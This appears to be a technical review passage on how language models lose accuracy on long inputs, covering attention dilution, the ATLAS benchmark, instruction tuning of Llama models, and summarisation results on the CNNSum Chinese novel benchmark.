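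To keep the same weight, the useful token needs about 0.7 points more advantage with every doubling of the input. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove the general version: guaranteeing a fixed weight takes an advantage that grows with the logarithm of the length. They also show why similar text does more harm than neutral text. If $m$ other tokens score within $\Delta$ points of the useful one, its weight is at most

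$$\frac{1}{1 + m\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

Ten tokens that score one point below the relevant token reduce its attention weight to 0.21, which is lower than the 0.27 in the example above, where 8,000 tokens score eight points below it.

### Which losses dilution can explain

Dilution of attention can explain the losses from both essays and visible spaces, because both add tokens to the softmax sum. If essay tokens get attention scores closer to those of the evidence than spaces do, dilution also explains why essays usually lowered accuracy more. The rarity of long distances in training can't explain the losses when spaces came before the evidence, because the evidence was still next to the question.

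Masked filler tokens get no attention, so the evidence competes for attention with exactly the same tokens as in the short prompt. Dilution therefore cannot explain why Llama still lost 50 points on the variable sums. The filler did change the distance between the evidence and the question, which changes the attention scores through the position encoding. Neither dilution nor distance alone explains all the results.

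Liu doubts that either spaces or masking is neutral. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU without filler and 57.5% with neutral text that brought the input to 4,096 tokens, but only 36.0% when the filler was spaces. Long runs of spaces themselves seem to do harm, at least in this small model. Masking also did harm. At 32,000 tokens, the same model retrieved 96% to 99% of the codes when the neutral filler was unmasked, but only about half when Liu masked it. Training texts never contain empty gaps thousands of positions long.

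The masked test therefore measures the effect of an unnatural gap as much as that of length. Liu reproduced the masked loss on MMLU, at 11 to 18 points with 30,000 tokens for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so how much 30,000 tokens of such text would hurt reasoning remains open.

In Liu's other main result, Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens when sentences of the same form as the evidence filled the input. But every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one sentence giving a different code for the same word, so the question no longer had a single right answer. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens without such contradictions, the five models Liu tested still answered 97% to 100% of questions correctly.

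### Dilution without new distances

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this more cleanly in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*. They trained a 600-million-parameter model to read a collection of documents and return the code number of the one that answers a query. Position numbers restart in every document and the query always has the same position, so a larger collection doesn't introduce unfamiliar distances between positions. They trained the model on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, roughly a million tokens. The attention figures come from one late layer.

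| Documents | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right document's share of the attention output | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Queries answered correctly | 95.8% | 75.2% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 0.2% |

Position can't explain this fall. It is steeper than the idealised calculation predicts because that calculation holds the right document's score advantage constant. A larger collection contains more documents that resemble the right one, and some of them score higher than it does. With 500 documents, at least one attention head in that layer ranked the right document first for 98% of queries, but with 10,000 documents the figure was only 8%. At that size the model rarely finds the right passage, so dilution and failed retrieval are hard to separate.

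Gollapudi and colleagues raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17% by training a version that multiplies attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the collection's size. Letting the later layers read only the 256 most promising documents raised it to 18.8%. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for the logarithm. In the paper's simplified model, weaker scaling makes all the tokens' representations collapse into one direction, and stronger scaling stops tokens from exchanging information.

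The correction can be small. The sharpening that restored retrieval in Hu and colleagues' small model multiplies attention scores by only about 1.28 at 128,000 tokens. In the idealised example, the same factor would raise the useful token's weight at that length from 0.02 to about 0.18.

### Reciting first, or reasoning for longer

Du and colleagues tested a remedy that leaves the model unchanged. They prompted the model to recite the relevant passages, then put only those passages and the question into a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method also added nearly 6 points without filler, so not all of the gain comes from shortening the input. On two RULER question-answering tasks, it raised GPT-4o's scores by up to 4 points.

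Reciting helps only if the relevant part is short and the model can find it. Translation requires the whole document, so reciting it would not shorten the input, and a summary may draw on any part of the text.

Reasoning at length before answering is a less dependable remedy. Bansal and colleagues asked Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to find one bug in up to 10,000 lines of code, or one faulty entry in a log of bank transactions. Reasoning helped on short inputs but made little difference on the longest. According to their proof, a reasoning token's attention weight on a passage limits how much information it can draw from that passage, so extra reasoning helps little unless some step attends to the passage well. Training the model for a few steps on the input itself, changing only the parameters that produce the attention queries, worked better. This raised Qwen3 4B's average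 score by 12.6 and 14.1 points on parts of two long-text benchmarks.

A long input can also make a model reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on average, and longer inputs shortened it by half. In a closer test on 30 olympiad mathematics problems, accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard ones. Shorter reasoning could lower accuracy even when the model has found and understood the right passage.

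### ATLAS: 26 models up to a million tokens

The models in Du and colleagues' study date from 2024 and early 2025. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models, most of them newer, at eight lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. The tasks cover retrieval, aggregation, multi-step reasoning, question answering, code, learning from examples, and memory of long conversations.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of three groups of results: basic operations, applications and two fixed-length general tests. A single weak group pulls this mean down. The general tests don't get longer when the others do, so the overall score understates the decline in accuracy on longer inputs.

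From 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, most models lost about the same number of points each time the length doubled. Dilution would produce a similar curve over part of its range, but so could a mixture of other causes. Beyond 128,000 tokens, the models diverged. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and a few others lost only 5 to 15 points by 1 million tokens. GLM-4.7, an open-weight model tested without reasoning, fell from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 66.4 to 54.4 over the same doubling.

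When an input exceeded a model's context window, Huang and colleagues cut out its middle, which could remove the answer. They warn that the sudden drops past 128,000 tokens reflect both real weakness on long text and the cutting of inputs that did not fit.

The averages below are calculated from their published scores, with Qwen3.6-Plus counted as a closed model. Each score covers all the lengths in its range and gives more weight to the longer ones.

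| Group | Models | 8,000 to 128,000 | 8,000 to 1 million | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, reasoning | 9 | 73.3 | 62.3 | 15% |
| Open-weight, reasoning | 6 | 66.6 | 50.3 | 24% |
| Open-weight, no reasoning | 11 | 46.9 | 32.3 | 31% |

All the closed models ran with reasoning switched on, so a fair comparison with open models must exclude the last row. The closed models still scored higher and lost less on average, but the groups overlap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best open-weight model, lost 17%, less than GPT-5.2 at 21% or Claude Opus 4.5 at 26%.

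Huang and colleagues observe that reasoning models generally lose a smaller share of their score than the others, and rightly call this a correlation. Three open-weight models ran in both modes, which allows a closer comparison:

| Model | Mode | 8,000 to 128,000 | 8,000 to 1 million | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Reasoning | 71.0 | 54.4 | 23% |
| | No reasoning | 63.1 | 50.6 | 20% |
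| Kimi-K2.5 | Reasoning | 64.3 | 47.1 | 27% |
| | No reasoning | 60.1 | 40.6 | 32% |
| GLM-5 | Reasoning | 64.3 | 44.3 | 31% |
| | No reasoning | 49.5 | 37.3 | 25% |

Reasoning raised all three models' scores over both ranges, but two of the three lost a larger share of their score with reasoning than without it. Reasoning models probably do better in the group averages in large part because they are newer and stronger in other ways.

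ATLAS includes neither summarisation nor translation. Huang and colleagues left out open-ended summaries because they found no reliable way to score them, and all their tests are in English. Results on its other tasks are a poor substitute because losses vary so much by task. When they extended the range from 128,000 tokens to 1 million, GLM-5 lost 81% of its score on question answering and nothing on learning from examples. The shortest inputs are 8,000 tokens, so the tests cannot show a collapse between 4,000 and 8,000.

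## Llama models before and after instruction tuning

Most people use instruction-tuned models, but much of the research on long inputs is on base models. Instruction tuning might only raise a model's scores, by teaching it to answer in the expected form, or it might also change the input length at which the model fails. Llama 2's base and chat versions have nearly equal average scores on M4LE, but this doesn't show which is true, because neither version had trained on inputs longer than 4,096 tokens.

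### Llama 2 Long

Meta created the Llama 2 Long models from Llama 2 by context-window fine-tuning, which is further training on longer texts, usually with altered RoPE settings. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta used another 400 billion tokens, about 800 times as many as Chen and colleagues used for position interpolation. Meta trained the 7B and 13B models on sequences of 32,768 tokens, and the 34B and 70B models on sequences of 16,384.

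Xiong and colleagues also raised the RoPE base from 10,000 to 500,000, because training on long texts had not been enough. With the old base, the 7B model could not return the first sentence of an input longer than about 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, even after extensive training on long sequences. A model can therefore fail at this length even at positions covered in training. Xiong and colleagues attribute the failure to RoPE's tendency to give distant tokens lower attention scores, which the higher base reduces by slowing the rotation.

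Perplexity barely reflected whether a model could retrieve text from the start of a long input. After 80 billion tokens of training on 32,768-token sequences, the 7B model had a perplexity on books of 6.55 with the original RoPE base, 6.34 with position interpolation and 6.32 with a higher RoPE base. Only the version with the higher base could still return the first sentence of a full-length input.

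Xiong and colleagues removed most of the long documents from Llama 2's original training mix and filled the long sequences mainly with short documents. The 7B model still gained most of what it had gained from the full mix. It did slightly better on three question-answering tests, but its improvement on QMSum, which asks for summaries of meeting transcripts, shrank from 45% to 37%. Long documents may therefore matter more for summarisation than for question answering, though adding more of them than the original mix contained didn't help on QMSum either.

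Most of the training can also use short sequences. A 7B model that switched from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens after 80% of its training needed 40% less computation than one that used the longer sequences throughout. The model that switched scored 11.0 on QMSum, compared with 11.5 for the other model. The difference was larger on questions about scientific papers, where it scored 25.0 and the other model scored 28.6.

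### A comparison with two changes

To turn Llama 2 Long into a chat model, Xiong and colleagues started with the short instruction data from Llama 2 Chat. In one version they mixed in ordinary pretraining text. In two others they added long examples written by Llama 2 Chat. For each example, Llama 2 Chat received a random passage from a long document, wrote questions and answers about it, and then checked the answers. The finished example contained the long document, cut to fit the context window, rather than just the passage.

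Qasper and QuALITY are question-answering tests, while SummScreenFD and QMSum ask for summaries of television transcripts and meetings.

| Model and tuning data | Qasper | QuALITY | SummScreenFD | QMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 12.2 | 56.7 | 10.5 | 14.4 |
| Llama 2 Long, short instructions | 22.3 | 71.4 | 14.8 | 16.9 |
| Llama 2 Long, short instructions and pretraining text | 23.7 | 76.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 |
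| Llama 2 Long, short instructions and long examples, learning from answers only | 35.7 | 59.3 | 12.2 | 13.4 |
| Llama 2 Long, short instructions and long examples, learning from inputs too | 38.9 | 77.3 | 14.5 | 18.5 |

Llama 2 Chat scores 14.4 on QMSum, while Llama 2 Long scores 16.9 after tuning on short instructions alone. Before tuning, Llama 2 Long had trained on 400 billion more tokens, with a different RoPE base. This continued training probably explains more of the gain than the tuning does, because both models' short instructions came from the same collection.

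The two models may also have received different amounts of each meeting transcript. In their tests of base models, Xiong and colleagues cut the beginning off any input that exceeded the model's window, so Llama 2 received only the last 4,096 tokens. If they did the same here, Llama 2 Chat summarised the meetings without most of the transcript.

In the closest available comparison, the base versions of Llama 2 Long scored between 14.9 and 16.5 on QMSum with one worked example in the prompt, and the version tuned on short instructions scored 16.9. The scores are close, and the set-ups differ too much to attribute the difference to tuning. A fair test would use the same prompts before and after tuning.

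Comparisons among the Llama 2 Long rows are more reliable. Pretraining text added 0.9 points on QMSum and improved the other three scores. None of the rows breaks down the results by input length, so they can't show whether tuning changed the point at which the models fail.

### The same models on HELMET

HELMET, the benchmark with two worked examples in most prompts, allows a more direct comparison. In its summarisation and long-document question tasks, a short placeholder replaces the document in each worked example. The prompt can therefore show a base model the form of the answer without thousands of extra tokens per example.

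The worked examples made a large difference on some tasks. With 128k tokens of input, the Llama 3.1 8B base model found the value paired with a given code 77% of the time without them and 98% with them. The instruction-tuned version scored 96% either way. On this task, the base model only needed examples showing what kind of answer was required. But the examples made little difference to its answers to questions about novels.

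HELMET's overall score is the average of seven categories, including retrieval, summarisation, and learning a classification task from many examples. The table below gives this average for four pairs of models. Yen and colleagues raised the RoPE base of the Llama 3 models from 500,000 to 16 million at inference because these models were trained on texts of only 8,192 tokens, whereas Llama 3.1 was trained for 128k.

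| Model | Version | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | Share of 8k score kept at 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Base | 41.0 | 39.0 | 34.7 | 21.5 | 0.9 | 2% |
| | Instruct | 51.1 | 48.2 | 43.5 | 30.9 | 1.6 | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B | Base | 49.2 | 47.8 | 43.3 | 32.6 | 1.2 | 2% |
| | Instruct | 58.6 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 41.3 | 2.1 | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 45.0 | 43.4 | 42.3 | 40.7 | 37.1 | 82% |
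| | Instruct | 56.0 | 54.3 | 52.3 | 52.0 | 46.5 | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Base | 51.9 | 52.9 | 50.0 | 47.8 | 41.7 | 80% |
| | Instruct | 61.5 | 61.8 | 61.2 | 58.2 | 49.7 | 81% |

Instruction tuning raised every score in the table but hardly changed the share of its score that each model kept as inputs grew longer. The 8B instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 had a higher average score than the 70B base model at every input length.

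Yen and colleagues report that the smaller tuned model also outscored the 70B base model on most individual tasks, but the base model did better on long-document questions at all five lengths.

The average could hide a change, because some categories get easier when a longer input includes more of the novel that a question is about, or more examples to learn from. In four categories (retrieval, answering from retrieved passages, citing sources and ranking passages), a longer input mostly adds material to sort through. Across those four, Llama 3.1 8B kept 63% of its score both before and after instruction tuning. The 70B model kept 64% before and 59% after.

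The point of failure is clearest in Llama 3. At both sizes, the base and instruction-tuned models lost much of their score at 64k tokens and nearly all of it at 128k. Tuning made so little difference because it doesn't change the RoPE rotation speeds. With a RoPE base of 16 million, the first slow pairs of dimensions pass the angles covered in training at about 55,000 to 60,000 tokens.

Training on longer texts raised the input length at which models failed. ProLong 8B, an instruction-tuned model built from Llama 3 8B and trained on texts of up to 524,288 tokens, scored 49.4 at 128k tokens, while Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 1.6.

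### Summaries before and after tuning

Tuning made a much larger difference to HELMET's summarisation scores:

| Llama 3.1 | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | Share of 8k score kept at 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B base | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | – |
| 8B instruct | 21.3 | 24.2 | 27.5 | 26.7 | 27.0 | 127% |
| 70B base | 9.4 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 67% |
| 70B instruct | 26.1 | 31.3 | 34.2 | 32.9 | 31.6 | 121% |

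The 8B base model scored almost zero even at 8k, so the share of that score it retained at longer lengths would be meaningless. Its failure has little to do with length. GPT-4o rates each summary as fluent or not, and any summary rated incoherent or repetitive scores zero, whatever facts it contains. Base models often keep writing past a suitable stopping point, which severely lowers their scores under this rule.

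When Yen and colleagues scored InfiniteBench's summarisation task with ROUGE, its original metric, the 8B base model got 14.3 and the tuned version 26.7. The 70B base model got 17.5 and the tuned version 31.3. By this measure, the base models were a little over half as good as the tuned ones, instead of nearly useless.

Long inputs may still hurt a model whose share is above 100%, because longer inputs also give it more of the relevant facts. Yen and colleagues cut each document to the test length but kept the same reference summary, so at 8k tokens a model has to summarise a novel from its opening chapters. The 70B tuned model improved up to 32k and then lost 8% of its score by 128k, even though it had more of the document to work with.

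### Where the models look

Tuning could also change which parts of an input a model uses. When MPT-30B, an open-weight model from 2023, answers questions from a set of Wikipedia passages, it does best if the relevant passage comes first or last. One proposed explanation is that tuning teaches models to favour the beginning, because instructions usually come at the start of tuning examples.

The base version of MPT-30B also favours the beginning and end of the input. Its accuracy varies by nearly 10 points with the position of the passage containing the answer, while the tuned version's varies by about 4. In Llama 2 13B, tuning reduced the variation from about 20 points to 10. Llama 2 7B favours the end of the input both before and after tuning, and shows little preference for the beginning. Tuning therefore doesn't create the preference in these models, and it sometimes weakens it.

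Xu, Ye and Ren (2024), in *Stress-Testing Long-Context Language Models with Lifelong ICL and Task Haystack*, tested a skill closer to learning from context. They put 16 classification tasks into one prompt, each with an instruction and a few labelled examples, and asked the model to perform one of them. For comparison, they gave it a short prompt with only that task. A model passes if its accuracy with the long prompt is not significantly worse than with the short one.

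Two extended versions of Llama 2 7B show that a pass rate can be misleading. The 80k version was trained only to predict text. Xiong and colleagues report that the 32k version was also trained on supervised datasets.

| Long prompt, tokens | 80k version: short / long prompt | Pass rate | 32k version: short / long prompt | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 47.6 / 60.0 | 100% | 69.8 / 63.3 | 78% |
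| 8k | 49.8 / 60.2 | 100% | 72.8 / 64.5 | 54% |
| 16k | 56.3 / 62.3 | 96% | 75.6 / 63.0 | 41% |

At 16k the two models were almost equally accurate with the long prompt. The 80k version passed far more often because it did so badly with the short prompt. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may be because it was not instruction-tuned. The models also differ in how their developers extended the window, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning. It does show why a small loss of accuracy is not enough to call a base model robust.

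### How short tuning examples could do harm

Instruction tuning changes the same weights that a model uses to read long texts. If every example has 500 tokens, no query has to attend to a key more than 499 positions back. A change that improves short answers but damages attention over 10,000 tokens does not raise the loss on these examples, so the training does not prevent it.

Mixing in long pretraining text makes the training loss rise when the model gets worse at using distant text, because the model must keep predicting tokens deep inside long documents. Xiong and colleagues added pretraining text to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned from long sequences.

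Tuning on long examples doesn't reliably help if the model learns only from the answers. With a 16,000-token document and a 100-token answer, standard tuning uses less than 1% of the tokens as training targets. When Xiong and colleagues tuned Llama 2 Long this way, it scored 13.4 on QMSum, below the 16.9 it scored after tuning on short instructions alone. Training the model to predict the document as well as the answer raised the score to 18.5. They attribute the improvement to more stable learning when inputs are much longer than outputs.

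Instruction tuning on short examples damaged Apertus 1.5's retrieval on long inputs, and training on long texts restored it. Later training without long documents also raised the model's RULER scores, so short examples are not always harmful. Their effect probably depends on how much the training changes the weights and what it rewards.

At 128k, instruction tuning improved how well the Llama 3.1 models learned from large numbers of examples in the prompt. The 8B model's score rose from 79.5 to 83.9, and the 70B model's from 80.4 to 81.4. These results don't support Yen and colleagues' suggestion that heavy instruction tuning may explain why some closed models learn less well than open ones from such prompts.

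Long outputs are a separate problem. The examples that Llama 2 Chat wrote for tuning Llama 2 Long were all questions and answers, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tuned the model for tasks with long outputs. Tuning on questions and answers can preserve a model's ability to read 16,000 tokens while giving it almost no practice at writing a translation of that length.

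## Summarising Chinese novels from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens

Wei, Yan and colleagues (2024) built *CNNSum*, a benchmark of 695 excerpts from Chinese novels in four length groups, and revised it for publication in 2025. Each excerpt has its own reference summary, whereas HELMET keeps the same one at every length. The team tested base and chat versions of several open-weight models, scored and read the outputs, and then trained some of the models further.

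### An excerpt and a summary for every length

Wei and colleagues sorted the excerpts by their length in tokens for Yi, a Chinese-English model family. Llama 3.1 uses about a fifth more tokens for the same Chinese text.

| Group | Excerpts | Novels | Average length, Yi tokens | Qwen tokens | Llama 3.1 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 190 | 76 | 15,721 | 15,324 | 19,097 |
| 32k | 195 | 71 | 31,844 | 31,026 | 38,557 |
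| 64k | 200 | 60 | 64,303 | 62,526 | 77,845 |
| 128k | 110 | 45 | 128,751 | 124,995 | 155,339 |

The shortest excerpt in the last group has 140,920 Llama tokens, more than the 131,072 in Llama 3.1's window. That group therefore tests Llama 3.1 only on inputs longer than its window, while every excerpt still fits in the window of Qwen models with a 128k limit.

Each group stays close to its target length, whereas the longest group of novel excerpts in CLongEval, an earlier Chinese benchmark, runs from about 43,000 to 88,000 tokens. A model that fails at 60,000 tokens can still get a decent average score on that group, and Wei and colleagues found that such averages hid the failures of some of their own models.

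The researchers began with 103 novels from the Chinese internet and dropped 27 that Qwen2 72B Instruct appeared to recognise. For the reference summaries, commercial models first outlined each chapter. Human annotators then picked out the main events, corrected contradictions and wrote the summary in their own words, leaving out commentary. The summary limit was 500 words for the two shorter groups of texts and 600 for the two longer ones.

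The reference summaries therefore hardly grow while the text grows eightfold. A summary of 128,000 tokens must leave out far more than a summary of 16,000, and two careful readers are less likely to choose the same events. Some decline in ROUGE-L would be normal even for a model that understood everything.

### Base and chat versions across the four groups

These ROUGE-L scores are averages over two prompts, one with the instruction before the novel and one with it after. The last two columns give each model's score as a share of its 16k score.

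| Model | Listed window | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | Kept at 64k | Kept at 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B base | 32k | 12.1 | 10.9 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 32k | 15.1 | 13.6 | 10.3 | 2.7 | 68% | 18% |
| Yi 6B base | 4k | 8.8 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 31% | 26% |
| Yi 6B Chat | 4k | 13.5 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 16% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 128k | 7.8 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 3.1 | 108% | 40% |
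| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 128k | 15.6 | 14.3 | 12.8 | 9.9 | 82% | 63% |
| Qwen2 7B base | 128k | 9.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 82% | 70% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 32k | 15.2 | 13.3 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 81% | 74% |

The chat version of Qwen1.5 held up better than the base version at 64k, twice its window, but both failed at 128k. Even the inputs in the shortest group were nearly four times as long as Yi 6B's window. Its chat version still scored 13.5 on that group, but it lost half its score at 32k and was slightly below the base model by 64k.

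Llama 3.1 8B base is the only model in the table that did better at 64k than at 16k, but at 16k it scored only half as much as its instruction-tuned version. It had also scored almost nothing on HELMET's summaries, so roughly flat scores at this low level don't show that it is robust to longer inputs. The two Qwen2 models declined almost in parallel. The tuned one stayed about four or five points higher even though its listed window is four times smaller, so the listed window is a poor guide to where Qwen2's summaries fail.

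The number of parameters is not a good guide either. ChatGLM3 6B 128K, a chat model about as large as Yi 6B but built for long inputs, scored 17.2 at 16k and 13.7 at 128k, keeping 80% of its score.

### Putting the instruction before or after the novel

For some models, the average score over the two prompts is not close to the score on either one. Both prompts end with "Summary:", but they differ in whether the request to summarise comes before or after the novel.

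| Model | Instruction | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B base | Before | 7.7 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| | After | 16.5 | 14.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | Before | 15.4 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 2.7 |
| | After | 14.8 | 14.1 | 10.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2 72B base | Before | 17.5 | 15.7 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
| | After | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.3 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2 72B Instruct | Before | 18.5 | 15.8 | 12.3 | 7.8 |
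| | After | 12.4 | 10.5 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

Moving the instruction to the end more than doubled the score of Qwen1.5 7B base at 16k and put it ahead of the chat version at both 16k and 32k. With the instruction first, the base model often kept copying the novel. This is a natural error for a model trained only to continue text, because the most likely continuation of 16,000 tokens of a novel is more of the novel. The order made little difference to the chat version, which had learned to respond to requests.

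Qwen2 72B did better with the instruction first, by more than five points at 16k. Wei and colleagues suggest that models with longer windows find an early instruction more easily. This doesn't explain the result for the tuned version, which has the same listed 32k window as Qwen1.5. It also doesn't explain why Qwen2 7B Instruct, also listed at 32k, scored almost the same with either order at 16k.

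The model can attend only to earlier text, so an instruction at the start can affect how it processes every sentence of the novel, but the instruction is a whole novel away when the model begins to write. An instruction at the end is close by, but the model has processed the novel without it. Which position works better probably depends on the prompts used in training, and the experiment can't separate their effect from other differences between the models. At 128k, the end seems to work better for Qwen2 72B Instruct, which scored 10.6 with the instruction last and 7.8 with it first.

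The position of the instruction or question affects accuracy in other tasks too. *LongReason* (2025) reports that on short inputs GPT-4o answered reasoning questions about equally well whether the question came before or after the text, but on long inputs it did much worse when the question came first. In *MGAL* (2026), where models fill gaps in a document with the right sentences, moving the instruction raised accuracy in the part of the document near it and lowered accuracy further away. However, many models in CNNSum were not sensitive to the order. The commercial models and InternLM2.5 20B typically scored within about a point on the two prompts.

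### How the summaries fail

A low ROUGE-L score does not show what went wrong, so Wei and colleagues also read the outputs. They describe these failures, which can occur in combination:

- The summary begins normally, then repeats one sentence or paragraph.
- The model completes a summary but does not stop. Yi-1.5 34B Chat summarised one 32k excerpt correctly, added a note that summaries should be under 100 characters, wrote a shorter one, and then repeated the note and the short summary until it reached the output limit.
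- The model copies passages from the novel until it reaches the limit, as Qwen1.5 7B base did.
- The model does something other than the task. In one case Qwen2 72B Instruct wrote an instruction to produce the last sentence of each paragraph, and then followed it with numbered and mostly identical sentences.
- The output is meaningless repetition from the start. Llama 3.1 8B base sometimes wrote only the word "Summary:" over and over, though never when the instruction came before the novel.

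They always had the open-weight models choose the most probable next token, which encourages loops. They regard this as only part of the reason, and also blame positions beyond the training length and too little training on summaries. The lack of training on summaries must matter for Qwen1.5 7B base, because its score with the instruction first was already very low at 16k tokens, half its window.

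These failures need different fixes. A program could cut off the text after a finished summary, and a different prompt can stop a model from copying, but neither helps a model that can no longer use the input. Wei and colleagues don't report how often each failure occurred, so their results can't show how much of a model's drop in accuracy each one accounts for.

Output length can be ruled out as the cause of the repetition, because every summary was capped at 400 tokens in the two shorter groups and 500 in the two longer ones, a tiny part of the window. Repetition is therefore not limited to long outputs such as translations.

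### Training on short summaries joined together

If a model fails because it doesn't recognise the task, practice on short texts should help even with long ones. Wei and colleagues had about 9,000 summarised excerpts from other novels, each 2,000 to 4,000 tokens long. They joined the excerpts at random into training texts averaging 16,000 tokens. This gave the models practice at late positions, but not at following a single plot for 16,000 tokens.

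They trained Yi 6B and Qwen1.5 7B for 400 to 500 steps with 16 texts per step, or roughly 100 to 130 million tokens. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, so most of the original weights stayed fixed. The scores below are again averages over the two prompts.

| Model | Training | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B base | Before | 12.1 | 10.9 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
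| | After | 18.3 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 3.0 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | Before | 15.1 | 13.6 | 10.3 | 2.7 |
| | After | 17.5 | 15.3 | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| Yi 6B base | Before | 8.8 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| | After | 17.0 | 15.6 | 12.5 | 8.7 |
| Yi 6B Chat | Before | 13.5 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| | After | 16.4 | 15.5 | 12.4 | 6.0 |

Yi 6B base's score nearly doubled at 16k tokens and more than quadrupled at 64k, four times the length of the training texts. Wei and colleagues attribute the improvement beyond the training length to the large RoPE base of 5,000,000 that Yi already had. They think Qwen1.5 mainly got better at following the instruction. The order of the prompt also no longer made much difference, with the two versions scoring within 0.7 points of each other in every group.

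Before this training, Qwen1.5 7B Chat clearly outscored the base model. Afterwards, the base model scored 11.4 and 12.1 at 64k with the two prompts, and the chat model scored 8.5 and 9.2. The reversal makes sense if a score depends both on whether the model attempts the task and on how well it handles the length. The untrained base model lost many of its points by failing to attempt the task, as its scores of 7.7 and 16.5 at 16k show. Training taught both models the task, which removed the chat model's advantage. The two still differed in stability, and Wei and colleagues saw more outputs of pure repetition from the trained chat model at 64k.

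The evidence from Yi is weaker, because its two trained versions were level at 64k and the one trained from the base model led only at 128k. The chat version of Qwen1.5 did worse at 64k after training than before, and nobody has explained why. These two pairs suggest that the base model is the better starting point for further training on long texts. They don't show that a base model is better without that training, or that the result would hold if all the weights were trained.

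### When an interpolation factor predicts the limit

Wei and colleagues repeated the training with position interpolation, which divides every position number by a fixed factor. Yi 6B has a default window of 4,096 tokens, so a factor of 4 should extend the window to about 16,000 tokens, a factor of 8 to 32,000, and a factor of 16 to 64,000.

| Factor | Window times factor | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | 64k, after training on 32k texts |
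|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4k | 16.8 | 15.6 | 12.4 | 9.0 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 8k | 17.2 | 15.0 | 12.6 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 16k | 17.0 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 12.4 |
| 8 | 32k | 16.2 | 14.4 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 64k | 16.1 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 4.1 | 13.0 |

After training on 16,000-token texts, the models with the three larger interpolation factors each kept most of their score up to the calculated length and lost much of it in the next length group, as predicted. The model with a factor of 2 was predicted to fail beyond 8,000 tokens but still worked at 64,000, as did the model with no interpolation.

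The range of position numbers used in the extra training may explain this. The longest training texts had about 18,000 tokens, so positions went up to 18,000 without interpolation and 9,000 with a factor of 2, both well past the original 4,096. With a factor of 4 the highest position was about 4,500, and with larger factors it was lower still, so those models were trained on almost nothing outside their old window.

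The results after training on longer texts fit this account. Those texts had up to 34,000 tokens. Dividing by a factor of 4 gives positions up to 8,500, and the model with that factor now worked at 64k tokens. With a factor of 8, the positions still ended near 4,250, and that model still did badly. This account is inferred from the scores, and Wei and colleagues did not test it.

Qwen1.5 7B, which has a 32k window, follows the simple rule after training on 16k texts. At 128k it scored 3.1 without interpolation, 7.4 with a factor of 2 and 12.7 with a factor of 4. After training on 32k texts, it scored 12.3 at 128k with a factor of only 2. That training had only covered positions up to about 17,000, so training on positions beyond the original window can't explain the score.

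Wei and colleagues conclude that training without interpolation is the stable choice for models with a large RoPE base. At 128k tokens, this advice holds for Yi, where every method of changing the positions lowered the score, but not for Qwen1.5, where NTK-aware scaling with a factor of 8 raised the score from 3.1 to 13.3.

### What ROUGE-L misses

Yi 34B 200K scored 12.1 at 16k and 10.0 at 128k, keeping 83% of its score, more than any model in the first comparison of base and chat versions. Yet Wei and colleagues found that it generally wrote one sentence, half a sentence or meaningless repetition. A model can therefore score 10 with output that is useless as a summary, and its score can drop only slightly on longer inputs even though it fails at every length.

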